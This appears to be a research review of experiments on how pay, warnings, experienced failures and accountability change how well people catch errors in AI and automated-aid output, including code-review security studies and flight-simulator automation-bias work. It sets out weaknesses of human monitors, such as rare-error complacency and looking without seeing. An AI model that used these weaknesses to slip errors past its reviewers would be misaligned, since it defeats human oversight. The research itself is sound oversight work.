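Rewards can offset some of the effect of rarity. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately than equal rewards did. When rewards favored one target and frequency favored another, frequency had the stronger influence. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of trials with many targets and feedback helped people find rare targets, but they also increased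 false alarms.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a similar result when they inserted test cases into a simulated screening task. Compared with having two people screen each image, inserting test cases changed the criterion for reporting a target, but they found no convincing evidence that it increased sensitivity. People who expect more targets seem to become more willing to report one, which is useful when misses are serious but does not necessarily make them better at telling errors from correct answers.

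### Experiments on paying people to check AI work

An older maze experiment provides some of the clearest support for the first stage of the model. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) asked 114 people to find the exits of difficult mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Each person earned $0.01 per correct maze in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. They followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the pay was higher.

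Half of the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, which made its answer easier to check. As measured in the statistical models, the highlighting had more than twice the effect of raising the pay fiftyfold. In a related test, the interface marked a path in blue from the point where it went through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. Making checks easier may be a better investment than paying people to do difficult ones.

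The effect of pay in the maze experiment may be unusually large because every participant experienced both rates. A participant whose pay suddenly rises fiftyfold can easily guess that the researchers expect her to try harder, so the experiment is also a good one to examine for demand characteristics.

Later experiments mostly found that bonuses made little difference. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review greenhouse gas emissions figures taken from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and deliberately included errors. Each screen asked whether the AI's figure was correct. The researchers told half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would win a £0.75 bonus. Those participants corrected slightly more figures, including some that were already right, but were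 no more accurate than the others.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, offered a much larger bonus for checking facts in AI-generated sentences. Participants who got at least 80% of their ratings right received an extra payment equal to their hourly rate. The bonus slowed participants down, but it did not significantly improve accuracy among those working without an AI assistant (68.9% with the bonus, 67.3% without). This group did better with the bonus on sentences that an AI fact-checker had misjudged (67.1% versus 61.4%), but that difference was only just significant, and Jain and colleagues made many comparisons. When participants could see the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not stop them from following the fact-checker when it was wrong.

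In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues told half of their 192 participants that they could earn £6 if an AI became substantially more accurate by imitating their way of questioning a chatbot. The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy pay because the bonus depended on the AI's accuracy rather than the participants' own. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or how much they deferred to the chatbot, and nobody won it. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered questions with a chatbot, one with a small payment for correct answers and one without. Conversations were slightly longer with the payment, but the results changed little.

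Pay may still affect checking, partly because some of these bonuses were worth very little. One in ten participants won the prize offered by Beck and colleagues, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per participant on top of a £1.95 fee. Jain and colleagues set a target of 80%, far above the average accuracy, so many participants may have thought they had no realistic chance of reaching it.

A more basic problem is that these participants already had reasons to check. Jain and colleagues explained why fact-checking AI output matters and urged people to put quality before quantity. Beck and colleagues suspect that their participants were already working hard. Under the inequality, extra pay changes the decision only for people whose expected benefit from checking doesn't justify the effort. If the instructions have already made checking worthwhile for nearly everyone, a bonus will achieve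 little, even if it would greatly affect users who don't normally check.

A larger bonus is also unlikely to help people find errors that require insight rather than patience. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study corrected 82% of figures with simple spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell. They corrected only 31% when they had to understand the rules for classifying emissions.

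Beck and colleagues also made it harder for half of the participants to reject the AI's figures, by requiring them to enter the correct figure each time. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other participants, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors.

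The payoff formula predicts this pattern, since a penalty for every rejection makes people require stronger evidence of an error before they reject. Ordinary use often carries such a penalty, because a programmer who rejects an agent's work has to fix it or have the agent try again. A laboratory participant may only have to click "no". Studies that make rejection easy could therefore produce more detections and more false alarms than ordinary use, even if participants read the trace no more carefully.

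Other researchers have tried to pay for independent effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model in which a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem herself. She does best to accept it when

AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − (cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one))

For example, suppose a participant values the effort of solving a problem at 1p and earns 6p for a right answer, with no penalty for a wrong one. If she would be right 80% of the time on her own, she should still accept answers from an AI that is right 64% of the time. On this account, people may rely too much on AI even when they know exactly how accurate it is.

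To test a remedy, the researchers had 180 people identify distorted images under time pressure. In the ordinary condition, participants earned 6p for each right answer, whether they accepted the AI's label or chose one themselves. A second group earned 3p for a right answer and another 3p if they had chosen it themselves. For a third group, this bonus was 6p but applied only when the AI had low confidence.

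The share of images on which people simply accepted the AI's label fell from 50.5% without a bonus to 13.0% with the uniform bonus and 19.9% with the targeted one. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the uniform bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in accuracy as statistically significant after weighting the data, but an ordinary comparison of groups of 60 people would not distinguish them from chance.

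Many participants who chose to solve an image themselves then gave the same answer as the AI (45% with the uniform bonus and 17% without one). Some may have reached that answer honestly, but others said they chose to solve the image to collect the bonus when they already agreed with the AI. If a study of agent oversight paid people to open the trace, many would probably open it, but they might not read much of it.

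None of these experiments paid participants for each error they caught. The prediction that such pay would raise false alarms along with detections therefore comes from the payoff formula and from research outside AI oversight.

### Where the model fails

People usually don't know the error rate, although the model assumes that they have a reasonable idea of it and act on it. In ordinary use, an unnoticed error looks like a correct output. Someone who catches 17% of errors from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time will see an error in only about one output in 300. Unless she learns of the other errors later, she will think the error rate is about a sixth of what it is, and may check even less.

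People may also fail to act on the error rate they expect. Skitka's students followed most of their monitoring aid's wrong recommendations, even though they underestimated its accuracy. Checking took some attention away from their other tasks, but they seem unlikely to have weighed that against the benefit of checking on every event.

Beck and colleagues tested whether early experience of an AI's errors changes how people review its work. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the next seven. They may have already had firm opinions about AI, they may have judged each figure separately, or three examples may be too few to change expectations. Participants' existing attitudes predicted their judgments better. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors, and they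 also rejected more correct figures, as we would expect if they thought errors were more common. However, Beck and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the skeptics could explain the difference.

The model also represents checking as a single act, whereas people decide how long to keep looking. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which more than a third of the cancers radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at directly. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner. In the museum example, the mother might open the trace because she expects an error, then give up before reaching the estimated price. A higher expected error rate or a larger reward could keep her reading.

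Incentives are less likely to help if a participant reads the line with the estimate without taking it in, because this lapse doesn't come from deciding that checking is too much effort. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, distinguish six ways people can fail to see something, even when they look at it. The participant may want the bonus, expect an error and still believe she has read every line properly.

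## Telling participants that errors exist

Researchers can change the error rate that participants expect by telling them that the agent makes mistakes, without planting any errors. Such instructions vary greatly in strength. The table gives sample wording for the museum example, in which the agent guesses the price of a child's ticket.

| Instruction | Sample wording | Main change |
|---|---|---|
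| Neutral task | "Use the agent's answer to decide whether to buy the pass." | None, apart from the effect of being in a study |
| General warning | "The agent can make mistakes." | May raise the error rate the participant expects |
| Stated error rate | "About one in ten of the agent's answers is wrong." | Replaces her own estimate with a number |
| Kind of error | "Look for prices that the agent has guessed." | Directs her attention to certain parts of the trace |
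| Known error | "There is an error in this answer." | Makes the error certain and changes when she stops searching |

A general warning that the agent can make mistakes may have little effect, because most people already know this about AI systems. It gives no figure for how common errors are, so participants have to guess. At best, it reminds them, just before they start, that errors are possible.

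Telling participants an error rate can make them check more or less. The programmer in the earlier example, whose threshold for reviewing was 7.1%, should review every change if researchers tell her that one in ten is wrong. If they tell her that one in fifty is wrong, she should review none, even if she would have reviewed some without being told a rate.

Naming a kind of error affects where people look. A participant told to look for prices the agent guessed can read only the lines of the trace about prices. She is more likely to find a guess, but perhaps less likely to notice that the agent looked up the wrong museum. She may also infer that the agent did guess a price, since the researchers would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

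If researchers tell the programmer that a change contains an error, a review will save her 42 minutes on average (0.7 × 60), so she should be willing to spend far more than three minutes on it. With a neutral instruction, she would stop when the code looked fine to her. Now she has a reason to keep looking, because she knows that if she has found nothing, she has missed something. But she may stop at the first fault she finds, even if it isn't the one the researchers had in mind. The researchers also have to ask her where the error is, since asking whether the result is correct is useless when she already knows the answer.

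### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) is one of the clearest tests of telling participants what kind of error to look for. In the study, 150 people, most of them software engineers, were asked to review 160 lines of Java code that let users register for a web service. The code contained two vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could exploit. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break fairly quickly.

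The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. They asked the control group to review the code but did not mention security. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and received a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist of security questions. One group's checklist had 22 items, including some that did not apply to the program, and the other's had seven, all relevant.

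| Condition | People | Found the logged password | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The security instruction made a large difference, but neither checklist added a statistically significant benefit. Each of these groups had only 35 to 41 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

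Braz and colleagues summarise the effect as an eightfold increase in the probability of detection, but the figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of detection are the number of people who found a vulnerability divided by the number who found none. In the control group, eight people found at least one vulnerability and 25 found none. In the three instructed groups together, 84 people found at least one and 33 found none. The two ratios are therefore

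odds ratio = (84/33) / (8/25) ≈ 8

probability ratio = (84/117) / (8/33) ≈ 3

The probability of finding at least one vulnerability was 24% in the control group and 72% among instructed reviewers. The probability therefore tripled, while the odds rose about eightfold. The two ratios are similar when an outcome is rare, but most of the instructed reviewers found a vulnerability. The threefold increase is a rough estimate, since it depends on the eight people in the control group who found one.

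The effect of the instruction remained clear when the researchers adjusted for how long each review took, so extra reading time is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Participants' comments suggest that attention also mattered. In the control group, reviewers who missed the logged password most often said that they had concentrated on something other than security.

The checklists surprisingly didn't help, even though they gave more specific guidance than the security instruction. Of the 76 people who received one, 32 found it helpful, and some of them went back to the code because of an item on the list. But one reviewer who missed the weak algorithm had thought MD5 was a good choice, and a reminder to check the algorithm can't help someone who believes it is safe. A few others read the list only after finishing their review, or ignored it.

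Reviewing this code is much like checking a coding agent's work, since in both cases a programmer reads changes she did not write. But even the control participants knew their task was to review code, whereas someone using a coding agent may only want a working program, and so might catch fewer vulnerabilities than they did. More than two-thirds of the 522 people who opened the experiment did not finish it, so those who did may have been unusually patient.

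### Not looking and not being able to see

Reviewers can miss a vulnerability because they are not looking for one or because they would not recognise it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations by giving people a second chance to review the same code.

The 146 participants reviewed part of a program for managing employees' vacations. The researchers said they were studying ways to improve code review and did not mention security, to avoid demand characteristics. For 80 participants, the program inserted text from the user directly into a database command, so an attacker could type something that changed the command. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. For the other 66, the program accepted a number without checking it, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering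 a negative value.

On the first reading, 52 of the 80 found the SQL injection (65%), but only 14 of the 66 found the unchecked number (21%). The researchers then revealed that the study was about security and asked participants about their security knowledge. After that, they told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the remaining 28 found the SQL injection and 7 of the remaining 52 found the unchecked number. The other 60 missed the vulnerability both times.

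A warning is more useful when people already know what a dangerous line of code looks like. The 13 reviewers who found the SQL injection after the warning must have known enough to recognise it, and most said they had needed a reminder to think about security. They raised the share who found this flaw from 65% to 81%, while the share who found the unchecked number rose only from 21% to 32%. Understanding why a negative number could cause trouble takes no advanced training, but reviewers had to think of entering one, and few textbooks would have prepared them for that.

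The experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. No group reread the code without a warning, so a second reading alone might have been enough for some of the 20 people who found the vulnerability after the warning. A few said they had already noticed the SQL injection but had not been sure it was a problem. The warning probably made them more willing to report it. Those who missed the flaw both times may have been tired or bored rather than unable to recognise it. People who missed the unchecked number blamed a lack of attention more often than a lack of knowledge.

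The 2022 experiment supplies the missing comparison group, because the researchers gave the security instruction to only some participants. But it can't show how many of the control participants would have recognised the vulnerabilities if someone had told them to look.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

People can learn that a system fails by being told or by watching it fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied the difference in a simulated spacecraft, where engineering students supervised the life-support system with an automated aid. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

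*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which every student was told that a diagnostic aid might fail and was warned to cross-check the system. During training, the aid correctly reported all ten faults to half of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure through feedback that they knew about both failures.

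In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one failure seems to have brought the first group close to the second, which the warning alone had not done. The analysis included only 23 students, so the percentages are imprecise, but the difference at the first missed fault was statistically significant.

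Students who learned to watch for missed alarms did not become more careful about other failures. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, and 74% of the students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave students wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. Similarly, a user who catches an agent guessing a price might check prices more often without checking more carefully whether the agent finished the task.

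*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a larger experiment that tested how long such an experience affects people. The researchers told all 88 students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. *Misuse of automation*, a conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey on the same experiment, describes this warning. Half of the students then saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student later saw a wrong diagnosis after either five or 20 correct ones.

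Nine of the 44 students who had not seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others opened 92.0%. This difference persisted even as the students who had seen the failure regained trust in the aid. Seeing a failure can therefore have a lasting effect on checking, at least over a two-hour session. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, who fixed more defects after seeing their first-round results, may have learned in a similar way.

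Participants can evidently follow an instruction to check by opening the right screens without thinking about what is on them. Of the 11 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of this experiment, five had opened every reading needed to expose the error, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In another experiment in the same paper, 18 of the 42 students who used an aid accepted its first wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Eleven of the 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

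Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments support this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but experiencing a relevant failure did make errors much less common. Every student received a warning, so the experiments can't show how many more would have accepted the wrong diagnoses without a warning.

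The large effect of the security instruction in code review is consistent with this conclusion, because Braz and colleagues' reviewers had no automated aid recommending an answer. An agent's final answer is more like an automated aid's diagnosis, because the user reads a confident recommendation before looking at the evidence. Warnings may therefore be less effective in agent oversight than in ordinary code review, particularly when the agent has summarised its own work.

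### What a warning costs

A warning that leads reviewers to expect more errors should also lower their criterion for reporting one and produce more false alarms. Braz and colleagues did not report how often reviewers in each condition objected to harmless code, so greater willingness to object might explain part of the improvement in detection. Reviewers received credit only for identifying one of the two vulnerabilities, but those who listed every suspicion would still have had a better chance of including the right ones.

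In the spacecraft experiments, students rarely rejected good advice, even though the researchers had warned them about the aid. The 42 aided students in one experiment diagnosed nearly 100% of the faults correctly when the aid was right. However, the readings showed clearly whether most diagnoses were right, and a user who reads an agent's trace may still be unsure. False alarms are likely to be more common when the evidence is ambiguous.

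There is also little evidence on how much time a warning adds to checking. Braz and colleagues did not report review times by condition, although people who spent longer were more likely to find the logged password. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no fault, about a third more than the 14 opened by students who had only heard about failures. Most of this checking took place when nothing was wrong. Manzey and colleagues found no significant increase in the time students spent verifying diagnoses after an early failure. These two results concern the effect of experiencing failures, and a warning alone may add less time if it changes behavior less.

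People who search for one kind of error may also neglect others. The vacation program contained an ordinary bug as well as a vulnerability. On the first reading, 76 of the 146 participants found the bug, but nobody reported it on the second. Finding the bug and finding the vulnerability were statistically unrelated, so about half of the people who looked again had probably missed the bug the first time. They may have missed it again while searching for a vulnerability, or seen it and not reported it because the researchers hadn't asked about it.

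Eight of the explanations participants gave for missing the unchecked number involved mistaking the bug for the vulnerability. Someone who knows there is one error and thinks she has found it has no reason to keep looking. A request to look for security issues in general may avoid this problem, because it does not suggest how many there are. In the 2022 experiment, 43 of the 117 instructed reviewers found both vulnerabilities, while none of the control participants did. To check whether control participants had stopped after finding one problem, Braz and colleagues repeated the analysis as if everyone who found one vulnerability had found both. The instruction still had a significant effect.

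Studies that plant only one kind of error and tell participants to look for it cannot show whether the instruction makes them miss other kinds. In the museum example, telling participants to look for guessed prices could help them catch more of these but make them less likely to notice that the agent planned for the wrong number of visits, and researchers who planted only guessed prices would record only the improvement.

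### Warnings in ordinary use

A study that warns participants about errors could be more realistic than one that does not, because ordinary users receive warnings too. Many AI products display a notice that the system can make mistakes, and employers may tell their staff to check an agent's work.

But there is some evidence that a general expectation at work has less effect than a request just before the task. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people with experience of code review. In total, 126 said their company or project expected developers to ensure security, including through code review. Yet only nine mentioned security when the researchers asked what issues they focused on. After the researchers raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

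Some of the 111 may have given the answer that sounded most responsible, and some people who did not mention security may check for security problems anyway. Still, the difference makes it hard to assume that an employer's expectation guides what reviewers look for in every file they open. If it does not, the control group in the 2022 experiment may be closer to everyday reviewing than the group that received the security instruction.

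A notice in a product is likely to have even less effect. A user who has seen it hundreds of times, usually next to a correct answer, has learned that she can ignore it without obvious harm. A study participant may read the same words once, from a researcher, a minute before she starts. The warning would then change the error rate the participant expects more than the rate the user expects.

Stronger instructions also have counterparts in ordinary work. A company may ask an engineer to review an agent's code for security, and a colleague may mention that the agent has been guessing prices. When a program crashes, the programmer knows it contains an error and has good reason to search until she finds it. Detection rates from studies with similar instructions could carry over fairly well to these situations, but not to a mother whose agent has given her a run of good answers and who only wants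 to know which ticket to buy.

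## Making participants accountable for the outcome

An engineer who reviews an agent's code for her company may have to explain herself if the code fails. Accountability is this expectation of having to justify one's decisions or performance to someone. It changes what she stands to lose by missing an error, whereas a warning changes how often she expects errors. Researchers have tried accountability as a remedy for automation bias. They also introduce it unintentionally in many oversight studies, by using forms with a box for reasons, which makes participants justify every answer.

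### What studies call accountability

Researchers use the word "accountability", or its near-synonym "responsibility", for at least four things:

| What researchers mean | In the museum example |
|---|---|
| Being told one is responsible | The instructions state that the decision about the pass is hers and not the agent's. |
| Expecting to justify decisions | The researcher tells her that she will explain her choice in an interview afterwards. |
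| Being scored | She knows that the researcher will see how many errors she caught. |
| Feeling responsible | She thinks it is her job to spend the family's money sensibly, whatever anyone has told her. |

Only the expectation of an interview clearly fits the definition above. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as a readiness to explain oneself to others. A person can have an obligation or receive a score without having to explain herself to anyone. If money depends on the score, the study is testing payment for accuracy rather than accountability.

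Researchers can randomly assign participants to expect an interview or a score, but not to feel responsible. They have to measure that feeling by asking participants about it, usually after the task. This limits what some of the best-known results can prove.

People with outcome accountability have to answer for whether a decision turned out well, and people with process accountability have to answer for how they made it. Most users of an agent have only outcome accountability, if any. If the museum pass turns out to be a waste of $20, the mother may have to admit it to her partner, but nobody will ask which lines of the trace she read. A programmer whose agent breaks a shared program will have to answer for the damage, but she has process accountability only if her employer also wants to know how she reviewed the change.

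The inequality for deciding whether to check suggests that the difference matters most when errors are rare. Outcome accountability increases L, the loss from missing an error, and only if someone discovers the error and traces it to her. Process accountability gives her a reason to check even if there is no error to find. If B is what she gains by being able to show that she checked, a review is worth her time when

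p × d × L + B > c

In the earlier example, a programmer who expected 2% of the agent's changes to be wrong had no reason to spend three minutes on a review. For outcome accountability to make her review the changes, it would have to raise L from one hour to more than three and a half hours. Process accountability would be enough if B were worth about 2.2 minutes to her. Participants who have to give reasons in a laboratory study could therefore check far more than people who ordinarily use a reliable agent and answer only for visible failures.

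But B rewards only checking that others can see. A participant who expects to be asked whether she opened the trace will open it, but may only skim it.

### Experiments with students in simulated flights

The baseline for this work is a flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it did not announce than students without the aid, and they followed most of its wrong recommendations.

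A questionnaire gave the researchers reason to suspect that responsibility was involved. Students rated how far the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. In Skitka's NASA report, these ratings correlated at 0.44 with the number of events missed and at 0.66 with the number of wrong recommendations followed. However, the students answered the questionnaire after the flights, so those who had relied heavily on the aid may simply have been describing what they had done. Cummings (2006) raises a related concern about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, arguing that accountability could erode if computers weaken people's sense of being moral agents.

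In 2000, the same three researchers published an experiment that made students accountable for different aspects of their performance. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that accountability for overall performance or accurate decisions reduced automation bias, and that these students verified the aid's recommendations more. This is some of the strongest evidence that accountability can improve checking, because the researchers made the students accountable before they made their decisions.

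The students' greater care may not have come only from having to justify themselves. The flight task had several parts, including keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and participants who are told they are accountable for accuracy also learn which part matters most. They might improve by watching the gauges more and the target less. Wilkins adds that in earlier research of this kind, the experimenter acted as an authority figure and stayed in the room. This is also a strong source of demand characteristics.

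Shah and Bliss found a benefit of accountability in a different task. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 undergraduates did a visual search task in simulated combat, identifying friends and enemies with help from an automated aid that was reliable either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

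This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. The gap between the two aids could have closed because accountable students did better with the poor aid or worse with the good one. If each student was in only one of the four combinations of reliability and accountability, the groups had about 13 people each. With groups this small, a difference can easily appear in one comparison and not in another by chance.

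Both aids also failed far more often than most people would tolerate in an agent they use every day. By the programmer's figures, a loss of 11 minutes per missed error justifies a review when 40% of outputs are wrong, but the loss must exceed 214 minutes when 2% are wrong. Even modest embarrassment might make people check the poor aid, but it may not have the same effect with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

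Wilkins tried to create accountability without an authority figure. He had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. He told half of them that they would have an interview afterwards and the other half that he was not collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they said they were to justify their decisions or in how they rated the workload.

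The instructions evidently changed what people did, though Wilkins himself calls the results inconclusive. One group expected an interview and the other thought nobody was recording the game, so the change could come from having to explain oneself or simply from being observed. The rating is also an unclear measure of accountability, since someone may feel well prepared to justify her decisions because the game was easy.

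### Airline pilots who felt accountable

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments in which students and commercial pilots performed simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Holding the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check that it was working correctly, and they made fewer errors.

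Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also report that people who saw themselves as accountable made fewer such errors. This correlation does not show that organizations would reduce errors by making people feel accountable, since careful people may both check more and feel more accountable.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 pilots are careful by temperament. A careful pilot has an 80% chance of checking the automation and, independently, an 80% chance of saying afterwards that she felt accountable. For the other 50, both chances are 30%. Feeling accountable has no effect on whether anyone checks. Of the 55 pilots who say they felt accountable, 66% checked, compared with 41% of the 45 who do not. The 25-point gap exists only because careful pilots make up a larger share of the first group.

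The pilots' performance could also have influenced how accountable they said they felt. A pilot who checked everything and flew well has good reason to say she took responsibility for her performance, while one who made several errors may prefer to think the automation was in charge. The researchers also chose to look for the correlation only after the experiment, which makes a chance finding more likely.

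Pilots' own accounts of their actions are not very reliable. When they explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs of a fault that they would have expected but that had not been present. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. During preparation, the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though they later stated in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

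The manipulation may have failed for many pilots because they already felt accountable to their airline and its passengers, so a researcher's instruction added little. This can't be the whole explanation, because some pilots did not report feeling accountable and so had room to change.

### Responsibility for a hiring decision

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability with a system closer to modern AI. Their 93 participants, nine-tenths of them full-time students, played hiring managers. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that showed ratings supposedly produced by an AI. For each job, the researchers deliberately rated two applicants too high and one too low, as if the system had not recognised an academic title. Participants had to open the applicants' individual pages to find these errors.

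A control group of 28 read only a description of the dashboard. Another 33 participants also read how the AI had calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check the relevant information before deciding. The remaining 32 read instead that European data protection law gives applicants the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing. They were also told that they were responsible for the decision, were obliged to verify the ratings, and would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. These instructions therefore combined responsibility for the decision with an expectation of having to justify it, although the researchers never asked for a justification.

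| Average per participant | Control | Information about errors | Information about responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot interview transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

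Information about errors increased checking on some measures, but only four of the 18 measures differed significantly. The effect sizes were d = 0.67 for the increase in detail pages and d = 0.63 for the increase in time on the transcripts, where d is the difference from the control group in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call effects of this size medium. Participants who had read about errors spent less time than the control group on the applicants' overview pages for both jobs.

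Telling participants about their responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Those participants opened 2.2 more detail pages than the control group for the first job, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. This range includes the 6.9-page increase among participants who had read about errors, so the study does not show that accountability is ineffective. It also does not clearly show that information about errors works better, because a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the difference between these two groups could easily be due to chance.

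Participants in the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the control group with a statement that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible (3.5 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale). However, the statement mentioned the data protection law, which only the responsibility group had read about, so they may have agreed more strongly because they remembered the instructions rather than because they felt a stronger duty.

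Neither text helped people choose significantly better applicants. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since every group chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average. Participants who opened more detail pages for the first job tended to choose better applicants (correlation 0.49), but the group that was led to open more pages did not choose significantly better ones. This is another reason to be cautious about the correlation among the pilots.

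An older experiment by Skitka had a similar result. Alone or in pairs, 144 students performed the flight task, with six chances to follow a wrong recommendation. Students taught that they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 wrong recommendations. Those taught that they must check it followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Students who were also taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59, significantly fewer than either of the other groups, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

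Telling participants that they had a duty to check therefore did little in either experiment unless they were also told what could go wrong. When Skitka told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring the system, the pairs still made about as many errors as students working alone.

### Why the results differ

The control groups probably explain some of the disagreement. Kupfer and colleagues note that participants in any experiment expect to be evaluated, partly because researchers urge them to take the task seriously. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had already found that this makes responsibility hard to manipulate. If everyone arrives feeling fairly accountable, the groups differ only slightly in how accountable they feel. Wilkins avoided this by telling his control group that he was not collecting data, and he found differences in behavior with only 40 people.

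If telling participants that they are accountable makes no difference in a laboratory, accountability might have no effect, or the control group might already be checking more than people do at home. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it had no group of participants who believed that nobody would look at their choices.

Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people perform better when they are accountable for the process but not when they are accountable for the outcome. This is reasonable in general but fits their own experiment poorly. They told participants that they were responsible for the decision, but also that they would be asked about their reasoning, which is process accountability. In the successful flight experiment, participants were accountable for accuracy and overall performance, which sound more like outcomes.

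A better explanation may be that accountability motivates people to check without helping them work out what to check. In the flight simulator, a student who wanted to be careful could check the aid's message against the gauge, which she knew was always right. A participant with the hiring dashboard had to decide which of ten applicants to investigate and what an error would look like. Learning how the ratings were produced, and that they could be wrong, may have given her somewhere to start.

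If this explanation is right, accountability should increase detection most when people have little reason to check and the evidence is easy to read. It should help less when people are already trying hard or can't recognise the errors. The explanation fits the student experiments and the hiring study reasonably well, but they weren't designed to test it. They also differed in their tasks, measures and instruction wording, so the explanation remains a guess.

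### Who the person has to answer to

Participants in a study usually don't know what the researcher would like them to decide, and this may make accountability unusually effective in the laboratory. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability generally helped most when people learned of it before deciding and did not know their audience's views. In ordinary work, an employee often knows her manager's opinion of the agent. If the manager is proud of how much time it saves, approving its work may be the easiest decision to justify.

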